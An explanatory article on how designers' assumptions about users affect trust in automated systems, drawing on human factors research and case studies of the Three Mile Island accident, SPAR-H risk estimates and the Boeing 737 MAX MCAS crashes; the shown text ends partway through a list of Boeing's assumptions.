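# How designers' assumptions about users shape trust in autonomous and AI systems

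## How assumptions about users enter a design and affect trust

Automated systems take over people's work or help them do it. An autopilot holds a course, a control system keeps a chemical process within its limits, and a classifier sorts medical images. People remain involved nearly everywhere, as operators, supervisors or customers, and designers have to decide beforehand what those people will do. A designer may expect them to read a warning light correctly, take over within seconds, or double-check an answer. A user assumption is a belief about what users will know, notice, do or trust that a design depends on to be safe or useful.

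Human factors studies how people perceive, decide and act when they use technology, and applies that knowledge to design. Cognitive systems engineering, which dates from the early 1980s, studies people and machines as one system doing cognitive work. Researchers in both fields have spent decades studying cases in which a machine did roughly what its designers intended, but the system of people and machine still failed because the people did not behave as the design required. Many of these cases involve trust. People may stop checking a system if they trust it too much, or leave it switched off if they trust it too little.

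### Why designers have to guess

In *The Design of Everyday Things* (revised in 2013), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguishes the designer's model of a product from the user's. The designer's conceptual model covers how the product looks, how it works, and how to operate it. The user's mental model is a working idea of how the product behaves, which the user relies on to predict what it will do next. The user forms this model from what Norman calls the system image, which is all the information available to them, including the device's shape, its labels, the manual, the website, advertisements, the salesperson's remarks, and experience with similar products. The designer expects the user to arrive at the designer's own model. But because the two never talk, the designer can communicate that model only through the system image and has to guess how the user will interpret it.

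A wrong guess can stay hidden for a long time because a wrong mental model often works well enough in normal conditions. Norman's example is a document that appears on a laptop screen while its data is stored on a distant computer. A user who believes the document is on the laptop has no trouble until the network connection drops. Saving then fails, and the user's mental model can't explain why.

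In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of the 1983 paper that introduced the field's name, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) write that operators work with a model of the machine, and the machine also embodies an image of the operator. That image is evident in, for example, the inputs the machine accepts or the pace at which its displays change. Hollnagel and Woods ask designers to match the image to how real users think, not only to their reach and eyesight.

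Designers also make assumptions about the work itself. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work-as-imagined, the assumptions people hold about how a job is done, from work-as-done, and argue that the two always differ. They retell a study of operating-room teams who received new monitors for patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a window with a fixed scale, and bring that window up on the screen before every operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the monitor never produced it without this setup, and an outside observer might well have judged the monitor a success.

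Norman's claim that designers cannot communicate with users is a little too strong, since companies do try out prototypes on people and collect complaints. This feedback reduces designers' guesswork but does not eliminate it, because much of a design is fixed before anyone can try it, and designers cannot test it with the users, tasks and faults of later years.

### Four kinds of assumption

Designers make assumptions about what users understand, how much they can attend to, how they make and recover from errors, and when they trust a system. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) showed how designers could get all four wrong in process plants, where operators monitor automatic controls and step in when something fails.

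Bainbridge points out that operators can work out how to handle an unusual situation only if they know the process well enough. They build this knowledge through use and feedback, and can recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Operators who are taught theory in a classroom without practice will probably not understand much of it, and will remember even less. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

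Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers who rely on someone to watch for a rare fault are therefore assuming something that people cannot do. Alarms and logs are the usual fixes, but someone still has to notice when an alarm breaks, and operators can write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are. Having too much to do is as bad as having too little. Human factors researchers use the term workload for the demand a task makes on a person relative to the attention and effort available.

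Bainbridge is sharpest on assumptions about error and recovery. A designer who considers the operator unreliable may automate as much as possible, then count on the same operator to take over when the automation fails. By then the operator's manual skill has declined from lack of use. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency starts without that preparation. A takeover also usually means that something is wrong, so it requires more skill than average when the operator has less. Written procedures help only up to a point because they cannot cover every possibility, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

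As for trust, Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose night crew switched back to manual control whenever no manager was there. Whoever installed the automation presumably assumed the operators would leave it on.

Real designs combine these kinds of assumptions. A plan for a person to take over after a fault assumes that the person is monitoring the system, understands the fault, still has the necessary skill, and distrusts the machine at the right moment. The plan fails if any of these assumptions is wrong.

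### From assumption to outcome

Designers' assumptions about users affect those users through four sets of decisions: how to divide work between person and machine, how to design the interface, what training or instructions to provide, and what the maker claims about the system. These decisions shape the user's experience, which affects their trust in the system. Trust influences whether they rely on it, and the outcome depends on both that reliance and how well the system performs at the time.

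Norman's refrigerator is a simple example of how assumptions about users can enter a design. Its freezer and fresh food compartment shared one cooling unit and one thermostat, but it had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". Users would naturally conclude that each control set the temperature of its own compartment. In fact, one adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Norman never learned why the manufacturer, General Electric, presented the controls this way, but he suggests that the designers may have assumed that how the refrigerator really worked was too complicated for buyers to understand.

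As a result, the owner had to find the right combination of settings using one control per compartment. After each adjustment, according to the instructions, the owner had to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle. The labels also gave a false description of what each control did.

Suppose the cooling unit delivers 10 units of cold and sends 60 percent to the freezer, so the freezer gets 6 and the fresh food gets 4. The owner wants to warm the freezer slightly, to 5, and leave the fresh food at 4. Splitting the cold evenly gives the freezer 5 but also gives the fresh food 5, which is too cold. Cutting the total until the freezer gets 5 leaves the fresh food with about 3.3, which is too warm. The owner has to change both controls together, reducing the total to 9 and sending five ninths of it to the freezer. No one would work that out from the labels, and having to wait a day after each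 attempt makes it very hard to discover by trial and error.

Norman observes that people who struggle with household devices like this one often blame themselves. He does not extend the example to trust, but one owner might stop believing the controls and never touch them again, while another might go on believing them and keep food at a temperature that nobody chose. The first owner's mistake is hard to undo, because a person who has given up on a system gathers no new evidence about it.

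*Conceptual models*, an essay on the website Essence of Software, argues that Norman misidentifies the fault in the refrigerator. If the only problem were the user's false model, accurate labels such as "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would fix it, but they would not help because users need different controls. The objection is right about the refrigerator, and Norman's own account supports it. He believed that he knew the correct model and still could not set the temperatures, because nothing showed which control was which or where the sensor was. The refrigerator that replaced it had two independent compartments with a control for each. Norman also sketches a cheaper fix in which a small chip operates the cooling unit and an air valve to reach two target temperatures. Both remedies change the mechanism. Once an assumption about users has determined what the person does and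 what the machine does, a clearer label or a longer manual can do little.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Users don't need trust when they know exactly what will happen or have nothing to lose.

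Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about the system lead to trust, which is an attitude, then to an intention and finally to behaviour. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and other factors can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Records of use are therefore weak evidence of trust, since a heavily loaded operator may rely on a system they don't trust. Designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

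Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Users can observe performance directly, but they often learn the purpose only if someone tells them, so an advertisement that overstates the purpose encourages them to trust the system in situations the designers never had in mind. Lee and See add that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one kind of information and can be quite stable when it rests on several.

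Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so it is poor when a large change in capability barely changes trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the system or particular times. It is functional when the person trusts individual functions or modes to different degrees, and temporal when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment or from one situation to the next.

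An imaginary speech transcription program gets 90 percent of words right in a quiet room but 60 percent in a crowded one. A user who works equally in both and always expects 75 percent is perfectly calibrated on average, but overtrusts the program in the crowded room and checks its output more than necessary in the quiet one. A second user expects 77 percent in the quiet room and 73 percent in the crowded one. This user's trust has better specificity because it varies by room, but very poor resolution because it differs by only 4 points when accuracy differs by 30. Designers who ask only whether users trust the system "enough" would miss both problems.

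Designers also cannot simply sort users into the trusting and the wary. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation unexpectedly detected more of its failures than low scorers did, 53.4 percent against 18.7 percent, when its reliability stayed constant. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research. They also report that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A team that tests a cockpit system on students could therefore misjudge how pilots will treat it.

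### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as relying on automation when one should not, and disuse as neglecting or rejecting automation that would help. Misuse leads to lapses in monitoring and to decision biases such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Lee and See give an example of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

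False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 percent of real cases and sounds wrongly in 1 percent of the others. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. Although the detector looks excellent to an engineer, an operator who hears about ten false alarms for every true one will reasonably learn to ignore it.

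Lee and See say misuse happens when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions. Often the designer made those assumptions and the user never heard of them. This definition is fairer than the word "misuse", which seems to put the fault on the user. Parasuraman and Riley call the designer's and manager's share of the fault "abuse", meaning that they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

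Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), describes how the user's role can become a by-product of designing a computer adviser. The builders concentrate on making a program that usually gives correct answers, and leave the user to feed it data and catch its bad answers. The user is responsible for the result but in practice can only accept or reject what the program recommends. Woods predicts that users in this position will come to reject everything or accept everything, and that they are especially likely to accept everything where a mistaken override would have serious consequences for them. Little was known at the time about how well people can detect another decision maker's errors, or how much expertise they need to do it. Woods quotes a complaint about chip-design software that would only do the whole job itself, and then left five wires unconnected. The engineer did not know why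 the program had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

### The person and the machine as one system

Human factors had a standard method for dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed listing a system's essential functions and asking which ones people should perform and which ones machines should. Engineers came to call this function allocation, and the lists were nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The method assumes that handing a task from a person to a machine leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

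Cognitive systems engineers reject that assumption. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that dividing up tasks by quantity cannot work because automation changes the quality of the work, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), describe a "substitution myth" and compare the expected benefits of automation with its effects in practice. Designers expect automation to free the operator's attention, but it gives the operator more activities to track. It also requires new knowledge, when designers expected it to require less, and leaves the operator without the context for a decision. Organisations usually use the time saved to ask for more work at a faster pace. Even the owner of a household robot that does a chore by itself has to set goals and check progress, which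 takes a different skill from doing the chore.

The alternative is to design and judge the joint cognitive system, the people and machines that together carry out a task. The builders of Woods's adviser considered it successful if it was usually right. Woods proposes instead measuring how well the person and program perform together, which should be better than either could do alone. But in analyses that treat an automatic monitor and a human as two decision makers in series, Woods and others found that the pair could do much better or much worse than the machine alone. The result depended mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alarm, the person's workload, and how the person went about checking.

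These arguments rest largely on theory and accumulated cases, and their proponents are not neutral. Hollnagel, who helped found cognitive systems engineering, and Dekker accuse human factors of treating people as unreliable machine parts, when people actually make up for gaps in the design by varying what they do. Yet they also report that early human factors engineers saw that machines could be changed to fit people. Bradshaw and colleagues expected machines to remain narrow in ability for the foreseeable future, a forecast that is now outdated. The case against simply substituting machines for people still holds, because a more capable machine also changes the job of whoever supervises it.

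The case does not rule out full automation either. Bradshaw and colleagues grant that some manufacturing jobs can be done with as little human involvement as possible, and Woods accepts automated decisions in dangerous environments. Bainbridge considers automation necessary for failures that develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, because no operator can respond in time. The automatic response must be reliable, however much it costs. Bainbridge concludes that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

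## Three Mile Island: operators were expected to infer the state of the plant

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down on March 28, 1979. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators cut most of it off because they believed the reactor had too much water when it was in fact losing water.

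In a reactor of this type, water flows through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and carries the heat to steam generators. A connected tank called the pressurizer holds water with steam above it, and operators use the steam to control the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high and should close when it drops. If the relief valve leaks, operators can shut a second valve in the same line, called the block valve.

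### The relief valve and its light

On the morning of the accident, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor loop rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, as the designers intended. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The core still needed water because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, but water was now escaping through the top of the pressurizer.

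A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the relief valve, whether or not the valve moved. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later in 1979, found that the operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, did not heed other indications, and were unaware of a leak that went on for over two hours. Engineers had installed the light after the valve stuck open during the plant's start-up, evidently to alert operators to this failure, but it could not show whether the valve had actually closed.

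The light was a safe guide only if the valve always responded to its signal, or if operators still checked the valve by other means when the light went out. The hot pipe leading away from the valve was one clue, but a small leak had also heated it before the accident, so the crew could attribute the heat to that leak. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve was also little help, because it did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

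In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust in the light had a poor basis in process, meaning how the light worked. They took the light to show the valve's position, but it showed only the command sent to the valve. Their trust would have been justified if the light had been wired to a position sensor on the valve.

### Why the reactor seemed too full

The plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. According to the NRC, designers had seen no need for one, and the staff assumed that the core was covered as long as the pressurizer's water level was high enough. This inference is sound when the rest of the loop is full of liquid, because any shortage then appears in the pressurizer first. It fails if water in the loop boils, because steam takes up far more room than the water it came from and can push the remaining liquid up into the pressurizer.

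Suppose the loop holds 90 units of water and the pressurizer holds 10. A leak then removes 8 of the 100 units. If there is no steam in the loop, the pressurizer level falls from 10 to 2 and the operators can see the loss. But if steam fills 12 units of space in the loop, only 78 units of water fit there and the other 14 are in the pressurizer, so its level rises from 10 to 14 even though the plant has lost water.

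The operators had readings of pressure and temperature, but as the commission points out, no display showed that the combination meant the cooling water was turning into steam. To find this out, they would have had to compare the temperature with the boiling point of water at that pressure. Water at 280°C, for example, is liquid at the loop's normal pressure of roughly 150 bar but boils if the pressure drops to about 64 bar. An engineer at a desk could look this up in a minute, but the operators had to think of doing so during an emergency, when they had no reason to suspect a leak.

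Training had conditioned the operators to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level and to avoid "going solid", which means filling the system with water until no steam cushion remains. Without that cushion, small changes in temperature can cause large swings in pressure. So when high-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the loop, came on and the level kept rising, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. When low pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, they turned those off too.

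Much of the core was out of water for extended periods. The commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods, and that hot cladding reacted with steam to produce at least 1,000 pounds of hydrogen. Each of the operators' actions would have made sense in a plant with too much water, but the commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the injection system running.

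### Alarms without priorities

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room, had recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing it but never resolved the problem. The designers apparently assumed that operators could sort the alarms themselves. Operators may be able to do that when a few come on over an hour, but an accident sets off many at once, when the crew has the least attention to spare. Multiple alerts caused a similar difficulty in the cockpit of the Boeing 737 MAX.

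The alarms were also hard to trust on an ordinary day. One shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Operators learn nothing new from an alarm that is always on, and a crew surrounded by them learns to carry on regardless. Tags marking out-of-service equipment also covered at least one indicator light. Operators at Three Mile Island therefore trusted one light too much and had good reason to distrust many others, which is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity.

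A computer printed a log of the alarms, but during the accident the printer ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, so the log did not show operators the current state of the plant. Several instruments also went off scale because their designers had not built them to follow an accident. After an incident in April 1978, an operator had complained to superiors about problems with the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

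### Was it operator error?

Other investigations concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error. The commission agreed that the operators could have kept the accident minor by leaving the cooling on, but thought this explained little. It thought the operators' training had prepared them for normal operation but not for serious accidents, and that the procedures were so confusing that they could be read as instructions to do the wrong thing.

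The best evidence for this view is that another crew had already made the same mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they were relying on the level. They were luckier than the crew at Three Mile Island because their reactor was at only 9 percent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

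Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, separately analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and an NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to act wrongly in such an event. None of these warnings reached the utilities. Two crews at different plants misread the same pattern in the same way, and three specialists had seen the problem beforehand, so the individual operators' character explains very little. Supervisors and engineers who arrived later at Three Mile Island were also slow to recognise how badly the core was damaged.

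Nobody had designed the control room for this accident, and Burns and Roe had never systematically evaluated how well it would serve in a serious emergency. The commission suggests that this was perhaps because designers had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system. A large break drains the reactor so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it before operators can take significant action. Designers planning for that have little reason to ask what operators will understand. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to intervene, and whether they help or do harm depends on what they believe about the plant.

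The commission judged that an accident like this was "eventually inevitable". That judgment goes further than its evidence, which includes several points at which one clear instruction might have prevented the damage. The commission also believed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage.

### A surprise for the people who studied operators

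The accident changed what researchers thought they needed to know. A National Academies panel on human factors in nuclear safety later called it a "fundamental surprise", a term from the researcher Zvi Lanir. A situational surprise is an unexpected event, such as a pump breaking down, that leaves people's general understanding of the world intact. In a fundamental surprise, people suddenly recognise that this understanding is wrong. At Three Mile Island, a trained crew with hundreds of instruments did not know for hours what state their reactor was in, and the industry's idea of a safe plant did not account for that possibility.

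After the accident, the NRC's special inquiry group commissioned a study of how far the control room's design, the training and the emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. *Research Needs for Human Factors* (National Research Council, 1983) uses the accident as an example of how an operator's incorrect model of a system can lead to disaster. According to the same report, researchers lacked well-developed methods for finding out what model an operator was using. The National Academies panel argued that human factors should cover the organisation around the control room as well as the control panel and the person in front of it.

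### Skills, rules and knowledge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had been working on these problems for years. He worked at an atomic energy research laboratory, designed a control room for a Danish reactor, and studied how technicians found faults in electronic circuits (Surfing Complexity, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026). In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (1983), he set out three levels at which people control their actions.

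- **Skill-based behaviour** is smooth, practised action without conscious control. An operator who turns a control to bring a needle back to its mark, adjusting by feel as the needle moves, is working at this level.
- **Rule-based behaviour** follows a stored procedure, which the person learned from experience or from instruction. "If the pressurizer level is too high, reduce the injection" is a rule, and the operators at Three Mile Island applied it.
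- **Knowledge-based behaviour** is what remains when no skill or rule fits. The person sets a goal, works out a plan from an understanding of how the plant functions, and tries it. An operator who asked how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and worked out that water in the loop must be boiling, would be reasoning at this level.

Rasmussen also distinguishes three ways of reading the same instrument, using a flow meter as an example. An operator who keeps the needle at a set point treats the reading as a signal, a quantity to track. The reading becomes a sign when it triggers a familiar action, such as recalibrating the meter because it does not show zero when the valve is closed. If the meter still shows a flow after recalibration, the operator has to treat the reading as a symbol, a fact about the physical plant to reason from, and may suspect a leak.

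The crew read the pressurizer level as a sign to add less water. To diagnose the leak, they had to read the level as a symbol, together with the pressure and temperature. Nothing prompted them to do this because a familiar rule seemed to fit, and people have little reason to begin slow, effortful reasoning when they already have an answer.

The causes of error also differ between the levels. In *Rasmussen*, a set of University of Glasgow lecture slides, Johnson attributes skill-based errors to ordinary variability in performance. Rule-based errors come from misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule or misremembering the right one, and knowledge-based errors come from incomplete or incorrect knowledge and from workload. The crew at Three Mile Island misclassified a leaking plant as an overfull one, so more practice at throttling the injection would have sped up the wrong response.

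Designers can use the levels to state what they assume about operators. If they provide only separate pressure and temperature gauges, they assume that operators will reason at the knowledge-based level whenever the combination matters. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), argue that an interface should support all three levels without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task demands. A display that plots the reactor's pressure and temperature against the boiling curve would do this for the leak. An operator could see at a glance how close the water was to boiling, and could also use the plot to reason about a fault that no procedure covered.

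### The case for cognitive systems engineering

Many researchers on this subject began by studying control rooms. Woods and Hollnagel recall in *Anomaly Response* that cognitive systems engineering started with studies of control centres at work, especially nuclear ones, and that the Three Mile Island accident prompted international efforts to re-examine how teams of operators handle emergencies. Engineers also began to redesign the old panels of dials and lamps around computers, hoping to support operators better.

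Hollnagel and Woods argued in 1983 that existing methods for studying people and machines worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. The operators at Three Mile Island could reach the injection controls and read the level gauge, so a plant could pass tests of that kind and still mislead its crew. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying cognitive functions, such as planning and diagnosis, from the first task analysis to the final evaluation of the design.

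They also argued that engineers cannot understand a system of people and machines by examining each piece separately. Their unit of study was the cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. They saw its behaviour as a continuous cycle in which each action changes what people see next. For example, the crew's first cut in the cooling allowed more water to boil, which helped keep the pressurizer level high and seemed to confirm that the crew had been right to cut it. Separate tests of the valve, the gauge and the operator would not have revealed this loop.

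### Putting a number on human error

Engineers who assess a plant's risk still need to know how likely its operators are to fail. Probabilistic risk analysis estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that lead to it, and human reliability analysis estimates the chances of human failure. The NRC uses a method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis). *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* distinguishes failures of diagnosis, such as misunderstanding what is wrong, from failures of action, such as turning the wrong switch.

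The analyst starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action. The analyst then applies a multiplier for each of eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each multiplier is 1 in normal conditions, higher in bad ones and sometimes lower in good ones. The analyst also adjusts for dependence, because a crew that has just misread the plant is more likely to fail at the next step.

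Consider a diagnosis under conditions like those at Three Mile Island. The manual's multipliers are 5 for extreme stress, 5 for high complexity and 50 for a missing or misleading display. Their product, P, is 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250. Multiplying this by the nominal probability, N = 0.01, gives 12.5, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. When three or more factors are adverse, the method therefore uses a corrected formula for the human error probability (HEP):

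HEP = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

The top of the fraction is 12.5 and the bottom is 0.01 × 1,249 + 1 = 13.49, so the result is about 0.93. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1,250 to 99, or about 12.6 to 1. The probability stays below 1 however large the odds become.

An analyst can now estimate the benefit of a better display. It would return the interface factor to 1, leaving only stress and complexity adverse, so the analyst can simply multiply to get the chance of misdiagnosis, 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25. If a relief valve sticks open once in 50 years of operation, and the core suffers damage whenever the crew misdiagnoses the fault, the misleading display would lead to damage about once in 54 years and the better one once in 200. This comparison gives a manager a reason to pay for the better display.

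The figures look more exact than they are. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, acknowledge that the method's source documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They trace most of them to an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, but this does not show that crews fail at the predicted rates. Serious accidents are too rare to test those rates well. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island both misread a stuck-open valve. Two such crews would both fail about 86 percent of the time if the true probability of error were 0.93, and 25 percent of the time if it were 0.5. Two cases therefore provide little evidence for one value over the other.

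Multiplying the three factors may also count the same difficulty more than once, because a misleading display makes a diagnosis more complex and both add to stress. An analyst who decided that the display already accounted for most of the complexity might lower the complexity multiplier from 5 to 2, which would reduce the result from 0.93 to 0.83.

Hollnagel and Woods's argument against taking systems apart leads to a deeper objection. SPAR-H gives an operator a failure rate and adjusts it for conditions, much as an engineer would for a pump in a hot room. But operators, unlike pumps, form a theory of the accident and act on it. The crew at Three Mile Island not only failed to close a valve but also turned off a safety system that was working. An analyst could not have predicted this from an error probability for "diagnosis." Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint that human factors treats people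 as unreliable machine parts applies with some force here, since the calculation also largely leaves out the many occasions when operators rescue a badly designed plant.

Defenders of the method can reply that a risk analysis has to assume some value. An analyst who leaves operators out in effect sets their probability of error at 0, or at 1 if they get no credit for stepping in, and either is usually worse than a rough estimate. This is a good reason to use estimates to compare designs or find a plant's weak points, but it does not justify reporting 0.93 as though someone had measured it.

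Rough estimates of the risk had been available before the accident. The NRC's predecessor had commissioned the Reactor Safety Study of 1974, known as the Rasmussen Report after the American engineer Norman Rasmussen, who was not related to the Danish Rasmussen who studied operators. It covered human errors as well as equipment failures, and found that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks that dominated licensing, and could have the same consequences. The commission calculated from it that, after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected. The NRC had not systematically used the study when reviewing designs. The regulator could have used the estimate to decide which kind of accident to prepare for, but not to predict what operators would do in it. For that it needed the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum,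 or one of the methods that engineers now use to predict particular errors in a new design.

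## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots were expected to correct a fault within seconds

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers recorded how they expected a crew to react if a flight control moved on its own, whereas the designers of the Three Mile Island control room had left most of their expectations about operators unstated. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted Boeing's expectations when it certified the airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed less than five months apart, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, a faulty sensor set off an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had expected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, compared Boeing's expectations with what happened on the flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

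### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. To counter this tendency, Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

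MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Tilting it, which pilots call trimming, sets the pitch the aircraft holds when nobody pushes or pulls the control column. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the two angle of attack sensors was enough to make MCAS trim the nose down, and MCAS moved the stabilizer back when the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

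This logic failed when a sensor stuck on a high reading. MCAS would start in normal flight, would never undo its own input because the reading never fell, and would start again after every correction the pilots made.

### Three flights with the same fault

A Lion Air crew encountered the fault on the flight before the first crash. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on as the nose lifted for takeoff and stayed on for the whole flight. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's.

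After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds and the crew trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light.

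On October 29, 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The sensors disagreed by the same amount, and the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and speed. The crew countered the first two nose-down inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but did not fully counter the last few inputs. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

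Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Shortly afterward, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The NTSB later concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane, though the Ethiopian investigators' final report omitted the evidence for this. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. He fully countered the next input, but the aircraft was still out of trim.

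The crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft began the dive that killed all 157 people on board.

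### From four assumptions to a "major" hazard

Manufacturers of airliners normally list the ways their systems can fail and grade each failure by its effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. This is called a functional hazard assessment. The grade determines how rare the failure has to be and how much protection the designers have to build in. One of the failures Boeing considered was MCAS moving the stabilizer as far as it could for no reason. Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on assumptions based on FAA guidance, including these four:

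- Pilots readily recognise a control input they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

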